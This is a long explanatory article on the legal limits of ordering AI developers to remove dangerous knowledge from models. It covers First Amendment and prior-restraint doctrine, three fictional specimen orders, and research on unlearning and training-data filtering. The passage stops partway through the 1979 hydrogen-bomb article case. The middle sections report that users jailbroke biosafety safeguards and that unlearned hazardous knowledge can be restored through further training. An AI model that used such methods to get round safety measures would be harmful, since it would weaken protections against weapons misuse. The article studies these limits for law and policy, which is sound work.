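# Legal limits on ordering AI developers to remove knowledge from their models

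## What an order to remove knowledge would demand, and the legal tests it would meet

A removal order is any law or government command that requires a developer to ensure that an AI model lacks specified knowledge. The idea comes up because models learn from enormous collections of text, which include material on virology, toxicology, nuclear physics and ways of breaking into computers. Much of this material is dual-use, meaning it can serve both lawful work and serious harm. Officials worry most about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, where one person with good instructions might do damage that once only a state could do.

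Developers currently rely mostly on refusal safeguards, which are training or filters that stop a model from giving knowledge it still holds, but people get past them. *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats ChatGPT's biosafety safeguards. The briefing also describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that users had got round the biosecurity safeguards on its models. Those users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant any harm. They may well have been doing research that a removal order would have made harder.

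Removing knowledge from a model goes further than making the model refuse to share it. A developer can filter the training data, leaving out chosen material so that the model never learns it. Or it can try unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so that the model no longer holds or can use certain knowledge. How well either method works is a technical question with legal consequences, because a court will want to know whether an order would achieve anything.

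The main legal obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech or of the press. Americans may generally publish, sell and read alarming technical material, including much about pathogens and explosives. No court has yet ruled on an order to remove such material from a model, so it is unsettled whether government may forbid a company to build it in.

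### Where US law stands in December 2026

No federal statute orders a developer to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The Congressional Research Service noted in mid-November that Congress has enacted no law giving any agency broad authority over AI. Existing biology rules generally do not cover models either. A July 2026 White House policy restricts certain experiments that create or modify dangerous pathogens, including agents first designed on a computer. It does not restrict purely computational work, including software and models, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country takes part. A second policy, from November 5, requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Its duties fall on the DNA companies and their buyers, not necessarily on AI developers.

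In 2026 a group of biosecurity researchers proposed limiting what models learn through "biosecurity data levels", a set of tiered access limits based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Most biological data would stay open. The tighter limits would cover a narrow band of pathogen data that could teach a model which genetic changes make a virus spread more easily or kill more often. The scheme would control who may get the data, but it would not give government the power to make a developer remove anything from a finished model.

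The executive branch has preferred agreements to commands, at least on paper. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities and does not mention biology. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A contributor to the legal analysis site Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed such a requirement anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. That point applies to removal orders too, so an agency that commanded removal without statutory authority would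 lose before a judge considered the free speech question.

Observers dispute how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, called it "voluntary" in name only, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers. Without the text, it is hard to judge how much pressure developers face. The government has also shown that it will use stronger measures, as when the Commerce Department's export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models in June. Meanwhile, six large firms signed a White House commitment in September on audits and internal controls, which Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*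 read as a continuation of self-regulation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the firms have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

In autumn 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would compel developers to take part in federal testing before releasing a model covered by the bill. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and any that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing grade for the tests, though it would have the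 department draw up options for licensing later.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defiance, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Three more bills took their current shape in November and December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

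- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It is a licensing law in the plain sense.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, make companies keep within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models".
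- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

In context, the phrase about inputs is about pacing, so its main target is probably computing power. But training data is also an input, and a determined agency might read the phrase as authority for data filtering. The other notable power in the SAFE AI Act is an emergency authority that its sponsors reserve for "serious and immediate danger", as Representative Jacobs puts it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary would get that authority almost at once, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

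A separate Senate draft, which still had no public text in mid-September, would also let the government block some releases and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The article also reports that Senator Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, had stressed biological and nuclear threats.

As sponsors and reporters describe them, none of these proposals specifies knowledge that a model must not contain. They would let officials stop a model because it is dangerous, and the knowledge it contains would be evidence of that danger. They are also unlikely to become law in their present form. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

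### Three specimen orders

There is no real removal order to examine, so this section uses three precise fictional ones, each of which borrows from current proposals. They differ in when they apply and in how much they leave to an official's judgment.

**Order A** is a regulation on training data.

> 1. A large developer shall not train a general-purpose AI model on any document on the Restricted Training List.
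> 2. The Secretary of Commerce shall keep the List. The Secretary may list a document, whether or not it is public, if the Secretary finds that it gives specific and practical help in making or spreading a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
> 3. Before training begins, the developer shall search its data for listed documents and close copies of them, delete what it finds, and certify to the Secretary that it has done so.
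> 4. A developer that breaks this rule shall pay up to $1 million for each day of violation.

Under Order A, anyone may still print, post or read the documents, and a small company may train on them. The developer only has to filter out the listed items, so it can comply fully and still end up with a model that has learned the same knowledge by combining information from unlisted sources.

**Order B** is a licence.

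An order to remove knowledge could bar large developers from selling access to a general-purpose AI model, or publishing its weights, without a certificate from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center would test each model with its refusal safeguards switched off, and would issue a certificate only if the model did no better than a reference model that never learned the knowledge listed in the order. The list would cover methods for making a pathogen more contagious or more lethal, producing nerve agents, designing a nuclear explosive, and disabling power or water systems by cyberattack. The Center could keep its test questions secret.

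Here the developer may train on any material, and compliance depends on the resulting model. The second clause defines "absent" in a way that a laboratory can measure. It also rules out the easiest way to comply, because a model that retains the knowledge but refuses to answer will fail. The text sets no deadline for the Center and gives the developer no special route to court, and both omissions matter under the case law on licensing.

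**Order C** is a letter to one company.

> The Department has determined that your model, now in public use, can give users detailed help producing and dispersing the pathogen named in Annex 1. Under its national security authorities, the Department directs you to modify the model within 14 days so that it no longer holds this knowledge, and to replace every copy that you control. Refusal safeguards will not satisfy this direction. If you cannot comply in time, you must suspend access to the model until you can.

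Order C targets a named developer and a product that people already use. It covers a narrower range of knowledge than the other two orders, but its timing is harsher. Its reference to unspecified "national security authorities" is deliberate, because an agency in a hurry might well word the order that way and leave its lawyers to identify the statute.

### The legal tests

American courts distinguish content-based speech rules, which apply because of the subject or message of the speech, from content-neutral rules, which apply whatever the speaker says, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume. The leading modern case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), involved a small Arizona church and its roadside signs. The town allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs giving directions to an event. The Supreme Court held that the rule was content-based, even though the town's motive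 was harmless, because an official had to read a sign to know which limit applied. It struck the rule down.

Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Stopping a mass-casualty attack is a compelling interest, so the argument is usually about the means and the proof. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children. It lost partly because its studies did not show that the games caused harm, and partly because it had not restricted violent cartoons and films. A government defending a removal order would face both objections. The Congressional Research Service cautions that biological designs from AI may not be viable and may pose no real risk, and a challenger would raise that kind of doubt in court.

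Intermediate scrutiny is the milder test, and it applies to rules aimed at something other than the message. The government needs an important interest, and the rule must not burden much more speech than needed. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to a law that would ban a video app with some 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that the government's concern was China's access to users' data and upheld the law without dissent. Because the choice of test can greatly affect the outcome, the government's lawyers would try to describe a removal order as a rule about a product's hazards, while the developer's lawyers would try to describe it as a rule about a subject of speech.

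A separate doctrine covers prior restraints, which are government bans or licence requirements that stop speech before it happens. Judges distrust them more than later punishment, because a speaker who risks a penalty can still speak and then argue the case to a jury, whereas under a restraint the public may never learn what it missed. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court wrote that any system of prior restraints carries a "heavy presumption" against its validity.

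*Bantam Books* is relevant to the argument over voluntary AI frameworks because it involved a Rhode Island commission that claimed only to give advice. The commission sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unfit for the young. It had no power to ban anything, but its notices mentioned prosecution, police officers visited to ask what had happened to the books, and a distributor pulled them from sale. The Court looked at the effect and treated the scheme as censorship.

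Licensing is the form of prior restraint that Order B takes, and the governing case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without doing so, and the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction anyway because the procedure was defective. A censor's job is to censor, the Court reasoned, and an exhibitor with one film and a slow appeal ahead will often just give up. A state that wants to license speech by its content must therefore provide these safeguards:

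- The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and must then either grant the licence or go to court.
- The court must reach a prompt final decision, and any restraint before that decision may only preserve the existing state of affairs for as short a time as possible.
- The censor carries the burden of proving that the law does not protect the speech.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in city parks, the Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need the full *Freedman* procedure. It still needs clear standards and a way to reach a court. Whether Order B is content-based would therefore determine both how much procedure the Center owes a developer and which level of scrutiny applies.

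A developer could also challenge an order as vague. Due process requires that a rule tell ordinary people what it forbids and not leave officials free to punish whomever they choose. Courts apply this requirement more strictly to rules that affect speech, because people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid speech that is allowed. A ban on "knowledge useful for biological weapons" could cover an undergraduate microbiology course. A precise list would fix the vagueness, but publishing it would direct malicious readers to the most dangerous documents, and if it were kept secret, developers could not know what to remove.

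### Four questions for every case

The cases on bomb plans, encryption code and gun files all predate any attempt to order a developer to remove knowledge from a model. The same four questions apply to each case.

1. **Is protected speech regulated at all?** The government may argue that training a model is conduct, or that weights are a machine part. It may also argue that the material falls into a category the First Amendment leaves out, such as speech that forms part of a crime. If it wins here, it generally needs only a rational reason for the order, and the other questions mostly drop away.
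2. **Does the rule turn on content?** It matters whether an official must look at what a document or an answer is about in order to apply the rule. A yes usually means strict scrutiny.
3. **Does it act before publication?** A yes brings the presumption against prior restraints and, for a content-based licence, the *Freedman* safeguards. With models it is not obvious which moment counts as publication: the training run, the release, or each answer to a user.
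4. **Does it fit?** Fit is how closely a rule's reach matches the harm it is meant to prevent. An order can reach too far, as when it takes from vaccine researchers what it takes from poisoners. It can also reach too little, if the same instructions remain in a library or in a foreign model that anyone can download.

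## How knowledge is removed from a model and how well it works

A court judging the fit of a removal order would ask how much dangerous knowledge the order removes from a model, how much lawful knowledge is lost with it, and how easily someone could restore the dangerous knowledge. Researchers have published measurements of all three since 2024, mostly using models far smaller than the ones that worry officials.

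A developer builds a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it feeds the model an enormous collection of text and gradually adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next word. In post-training, it trains the model further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. What the model learns is spread across billions of weights. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can find a fact in those weights and delete it like a row in a database. A developer has to change the training text, the weights as a whole, or the model's answers.

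### What each method changes

In data filtering, the developer uses a program to score each training document by how closely it matches the unwanted subject, discards those above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more weapons material but also more textbooks. The discarded text never affects the weights, but the model can still learn whatever can be inferred from the remaining documents. Filtering can't remove knowledge from an existing model, so the developer would have to train a new one.

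In unlearning, the developer of a trained model collects a "forget" set of text on the unwanted subject and a "retain" set on other matters. The developer then trains the model a little more, so that the model does badly on the forget set but performs as before on the retain set. This takes far less computation than training from scratch. The weights change, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach.

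Refusal safeguards come in two kinds. A developer can train the model to decline harmful requests, which changes its behaviour but leaves most of what it learned in place. It can also check users' questions and the model's answers with separate filters, without changing the model's weights. The filters only work while the developer runs the model on its own computers, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one with published weights) can run it without them.

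### How researchers measure removal

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of how well removal methods work. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, and cost more than $200,000 to produce. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. Researchers usually pair it with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects including law, history and the sciences. A good removal method lowers the WMDP score to about 25% without changing the MMLU score.

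The benchmark is called a proxy because its questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part of building weapons or is closely related to it. A public exam on building weapons would itself be a hazard. The team also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The two models they tested scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions are a fair substitute for the sensitive ones. The team cautioned that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may lack the reasoning to turn scattered facts into a weapon.

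Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side. If Order B relied on a test with this kind of flaw, a developer could fail the test even if its model knew very little.

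Order B's reference model, which never learned the listed knowledge, corresponds in research to a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Researchers often call this kind of retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues put the term in quotation marks because retraining removes only information that appears directly in the discarded documents. The new model may still hold the unwanted knowledge in patterns it learned from the remaining documents, and may still produce it in its answers. They add that it is also difficult to choose which documents to discard.

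### Unlearning a trained model

Li and colleagues also built an unlearning method called CUT, which changes the model's activations, the internal signals that pass through the network as it processes text. They compared the model's signals when it was told it was a novice in a subject with its signals when it was told it was an expert. They then trained the model to shift its signals in the novice direction on hazardous text, with a penalty for any change on ordinary text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two models they treated, whose names include their size in billions of weights.

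| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | General ability (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Three older methods did worse on Zephyr-7B. None got the biology score below 45%, and all of them cost more general ability.

The team then checked whether the unlearned model still held hidden knowledge. They trained a simple program to read the answers off the model's internal signals, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated jailbreak, which drew the answers out of the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. However, they tried the jailbreak on just one question from each subject.

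Later work has been less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed attempts to make safeguards survive further training and concluded that several hundred training steps or fewer could consistently undo the safeguards. Bogen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used unlearning to try to remove a model's biohazard knowledge, then recovered that knowledge by training the model on harmless, unrelated text. If the knowledge can return without being taught again, the unlearning probably never removed it.

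Researchers still do much of their testing on small models. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) both use Zephyr-7B in their standard WMDP set-up, the model Li and colleagues used two years earlier. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has about 400 times as many weights. An agency that ordered unlearning on a model that large would have little published evidence that it works at that scale.

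### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest published case for filtering. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained two or more of those terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training collection. In a milder version, a second program reviewed flagged documents during the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

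The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions in the harder format. The team saw no loss of unrelated ability.

When researchers tried to teach the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly weakened circuit-breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous topics.

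O'Brien and colleagues noted several limits to this result. Their models were weaker than other open models of similar size, and they tested them only with multiple-choice questions. They also wrote that 10,000 steps is not very many, since someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They thought the main obstacle for an attacker may be finding good material to train on. The result is therefore less reassuring where that material is easy to find.

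Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's own experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions and the unfiltered one 33.7%. Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Both descriptions are accurate, and in court the government would cite the 33% reduction while the developer would cite the 2.9-point drop. The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose.

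One filter that Chen and colleagues rejected is a warning for anyone drafting Order A. The filter, a classifier that prompted a large model with written rules, did best at sorting sample documents that a model had written. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the hazardous score went up slightly. They suggested that real documents differ from the samples, and that harm is hard to specify in a simple prompt.

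### Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial example

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Before publishing the weights, it removed security-related training data because it did not want the open model to exceed the hacking ability already available, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

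*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tested the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills. The test gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and asked it to write a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%, so the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed. Even with the cuts, the model did much better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

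The cuts probably did so little for two reasons. First, Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security content scattered through general coding data and to security exercises in post-training, and removed both, but it kept the ordinary coding tasks. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, so a model that gets better at coding may well get better at hacking. Second, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts could not affect anything K3 had already learned in pretraining.

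On December 8 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own test results in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June 2026 model, on three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

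Moonshot's test also suggests that an order to one company might not achieve much. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so an attacker held back by Moonshot's removal of knowledge could download that model instead.

### How missing knowledge comes back

A model can produce things that its training data never contained, because training teaches it patterns as well as facts. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Those included people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey even though it was not trained on Disney's own pictures. The problem is more serious in chemistry, where the formulas of some toxic molecules can be derived from what a high-school course teaches. A developer who filtered out every paper on poisons would also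 have to remove high-school chemistry to keep the model from deriving those formulas.

Users can also supply the knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a test of 1,000 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the filtered models did well. Filtering may therefore achieve little for a model that can search the web when the material is easy to find. The researchers noted, though, that the model then adds little danger, since a person could run the same search. Circuit-breaking stopped models from using the supplied passage, but none of the methods they tried withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

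If unlearning has only disrupted a model's access to some knowledge, a little further training may restore it. A model that never learned the material has to be taught it from the beginning, which takes more data and time. This is probably why filtering the training data held up much better than unlearning in the *Deep Ignorance* tests.

But filtering may lose some of that advantage as models improve, because models that reason better need fewer facts to work out what was removed. O'Brien, the study's lead author, wrote on the forum LessWrong that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as capabilities grow.

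### Lawful knowledge that goes too

Removing dangerous knowledge mainly weakens a model in closely related subjects. After CUT, Zephyr-7B kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security, which are introductory subjects that nurses and network administrators study. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with filtering, where an overly strict threshold mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

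*Deep Ignorance* found that filtering did not reduce the model's other abilities, but it left virology and medical genetics out of its general-ability scores because those questions overlapped too much with the hazardous ones. That makes sense for measuring side effects on unrelated subjects. However, the scores don't measure how much lawful virology knowledge filtering removed, which a vaccine laboratory challenging an order would want to know.

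A developer can reduce the loss by giving approved users access to the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues proposed giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a filtered model that could consult a restricted library for trusted users. An order that allowed either arrangement would be less restrictive than a flat ban, so a challenger could cite both as alternatives. Both require the developer to control who uses the model, so neither works once the weights are public.

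### Removing data, suppressing answers and preventing misuse

Lawmakers who talk about making a model forget may have any of three goals in mind. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that achieving one of these goals does not achieve the others.

- Removing data means that chosen documents had no influence on the weights. It is the only one of the three that a developer can guarantee, and it usually requires retraining.
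- Suppressing answers means that the model is unlikely to produce certain content. Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models belongs here, in their view, along with output filters.
- Preventing misuse means that nobody does harm with what the model provides. This depends on people as much as on the model.

In their example of the last problem, a user already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand one step. The model explains an ordinary chemical reaction, as any textbook might, and the user can now finish. No removal method would have prevented the answer, because nothing in it was dangerous. The argument weakens any claim that an order would prevent an attack rather than make one harder. It does not show that removal is pointless, since it also applies to textbooks and search engines.

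The distinction also affects how a government should word an order. Order A requires only the removal of data, so it guarantees nothing about the model's answers. Order C requires that a model no longer hold certain knowledge, but allows only 14 days. Unlearning is about the only method available in that time, and it mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. A developer could do everything possible by the deadline and still be in breach if a researcher later got the model to reveal the knowledge.

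Bogen and colleagues therefore advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and not to impose massive fines just because a model's output still resembles what the developer removed. They doubted that the methods would improve much soon. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that they were too pessimistic about narrow scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. Moonshot's results for broad skills like hacking are closer to what Bogen and colleagues expected.

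## Publication bans and atomic secrets in the United States

In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. His order is the closest American precedent for a ban on dangerous technical knowledge. To issue it, he had to overcome the presumption against prior restraints, which the Supreme Court had established in 1931 and applied to national security in 1971.

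### *Near v. Minnesota* and the troopship exception

J. M. Near published the *Saturday Press*, a viciously antisemitic Minneapolis paper that accused the mayor, the police chief and the city's two largest newspapers of taking orders from gangsters. Minnesota law allowed a judge to close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance, and a trial court barred Near from publishing future issues.

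The Supreme Court reversed that order in 1931 by five votes to four. In a passage that later courts rely on, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent restraints before publication (Princeton University, *Prior Restraint of Expression*, an abridged teaching edition of the opinions). Officials whom Near had libelled could still sue him afterwards. But the Minnesota law made him convince a judge that his charges were true and his motives good or lose the paper, which Hughes called "the essence of censorship".

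Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, argued that Minnesota had not restrained anything in advance. No official had read the paper before it went on sale, and the court had acted only after Near had published several issues and a judge had found them a nuisance. Hughes looked instead at the practical effect, that Near could not publish the next issue. The disagreement bears on Order C, the letter to one company about a model that people already use, because after *Near* the government could not escape the doctrine simply by pointing out that the company had already released the model.

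Hughes also wrote that the protection has limits. In wartime, he said, nobody would question that a government might stop people from obstructing recruitment or from publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". The case concerned a Minneapolis scandal sheet, so this exception did not affect the decision. Yet later arguments about banning dangerous information have mostly been about how far the exception extends. Instructions for making a weapon have few of the features of a troopship's sailing date, which is a single fact that few people know, that an enemy can act on at once, and that is useless after the ship arrives.

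### The Pentagon Papers

The government tried to widen the exception forty years later, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The *Times* had obtained a classified 47-volume history of American decision-making on Vietnam. It worked on the history in secret for about three months and began printing extracts in June. The government objected by telegram the next day and went to court, and it later sued the *Washington Post* as well. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the cases together on June 26 and ruled six to three for the newspapers four days later.

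The Court's three-paragraph opinion repeats the presumption from *Bantam Books*, adds that the government has a heavy burden of justifying any restraint, and concludes that the government had not met that burden. It does not explain what would have met it. Each of the nine justices also wrote separately, so lawyers have had to look for a test in the individual opinions.

Justice Potter Stewart's opinion has had the most influence. He believed the government was right that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". That standard is very demanding, since it excludes damage that is merely likely, and probably also damage that depends on what several other people later decide to do. Lawyers now often treat it as the general rule. *Governing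 AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study by two researchers at AI safety organizations of how the United States might lawfully restrict AI, cites Stewart's opinion as that of the whole Court, although only he and Justice Byron White signed it.

Justice William Brennan set a stricter test. He thought a judge should not issue even a temporary order without proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like an attack on a troopship already at sea. The government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" harm the country, which he considered insufficient. He allowed, for the sake of argument, that modern weapons might justify suppressing information in peacetime if it would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust". In a footnote he set aside *Freedman*, the film licensing case, because it concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. A developer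 facing Order B would cite that footnote to argue that even a short wait for a licence is too long when the speech is protected.

No statute authorized the government to seek the ban, and it relied instead on the president's powers over foreign affairs and the armed forces. The justices differed on how much the lack of a statute mattered, which left open whether an act of Congress would have changed the result.

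| Justices | Vote | Would a statute have mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | For the newspapers | No. They thought the First Amendment leaves no room for such a ban. |
| Brennan | For the newspapers | He did not rely on its absence. He required proof of immediate catastrophe. |
| Stewart, White | For the newspapers | Possibly. They left open how they would judge a specific law. |
| Marshall | For the newspapers | Yes. Congress had refused to give the president this power. |
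| Burger, Harlan, Blackmun | For keeping the ban while the cases continued | They would have kept it without one. |

White said the government had failed to justify an injunction, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law allowing civil suits of this kind, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. Justice Thurgood Marshall based his argument entirely on the separation of powers. He thought judges could not use injunctions to impose restrictions that Congress had declined to enact. Congress had rejected a proposal in 1917 to let the president prohibit the publication of defence information, and another in 1957 to make it a crime to disclose secret documents.

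A lawyer defending a removal law could therefore argue that up to six justices, these three and the three dissenters, might have accepted an injunction that Congress had authorized. This count is speculative because none of the three in the majority promised to uphold such a law, and Stewart would presumably still have considered the damage. But it explains why those who have since tried to distinguish the Pentagon Papers case have begun by looking for a statute.

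White added that the newspapers could still be prosecuted even though the government had been denied an injunction. He pointed to existing crimes, including publishing classified information about American codes, and said he would have no difficulty upholding convictions on facts that did not justify a ban. Congress thus has more room to punish a dangerous disclosure than to prevent it. Punishment is less useful to the government when it fears an epidemic, because a prosecution would come too late.

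### Knowledge that is secret from the start

Marshall listed the Atomic Energy Act in a footnote among the laws that punish the disclosure of dangerous information. The secrecy it imposes began as a voluntary practice among scientists, which the government had not requested. Arvin Quist's history for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, posted by the Federation of American Scientists as *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes how the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in February 1939 not to publish work on nuclear fission. The first attempt failed, partly because he could not get the French to agree. By June 1940 American physicists had a committee that reviewed papers before publication and sent sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers.

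The arrangement had some effect. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got them wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. But a Soviet expert noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

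Congress turned wartime secrecy into permanent law in 1946 and revised that law in 1954. Quist calls the 1946 Act and its successor the only US statutes that set up a program to restrict the dissemination of information, although patent secrecy orders do something similar for inventions. The central term is "Restricted Data", which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

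Under the Atomic Energy Act, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, and an official has to act to make it public. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. Ordinarily, an official classifies a government document after reviewing it and deciding that it is sensitive. Mark and Scher note that Restricted Data need not come from the government and that the rule extends to academic research. On that reading, a physicist who works out a weapon design alone from library books has produced Restricted Data, and perhaps so has a model that does the same.

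The Act makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. A lesser offence requires only "reason to believe" that the data will be used in those ways. The injunction clause, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The clause does not mention publication or the press, and it also applies to people who break the Act's rules on entering or photographing nuclear sites.

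### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin. He had no access to classified documents. He and the magazine maintained that a diligent researcher could find everything in the article, and that showing this would expose the government's secrecy as ineffective.

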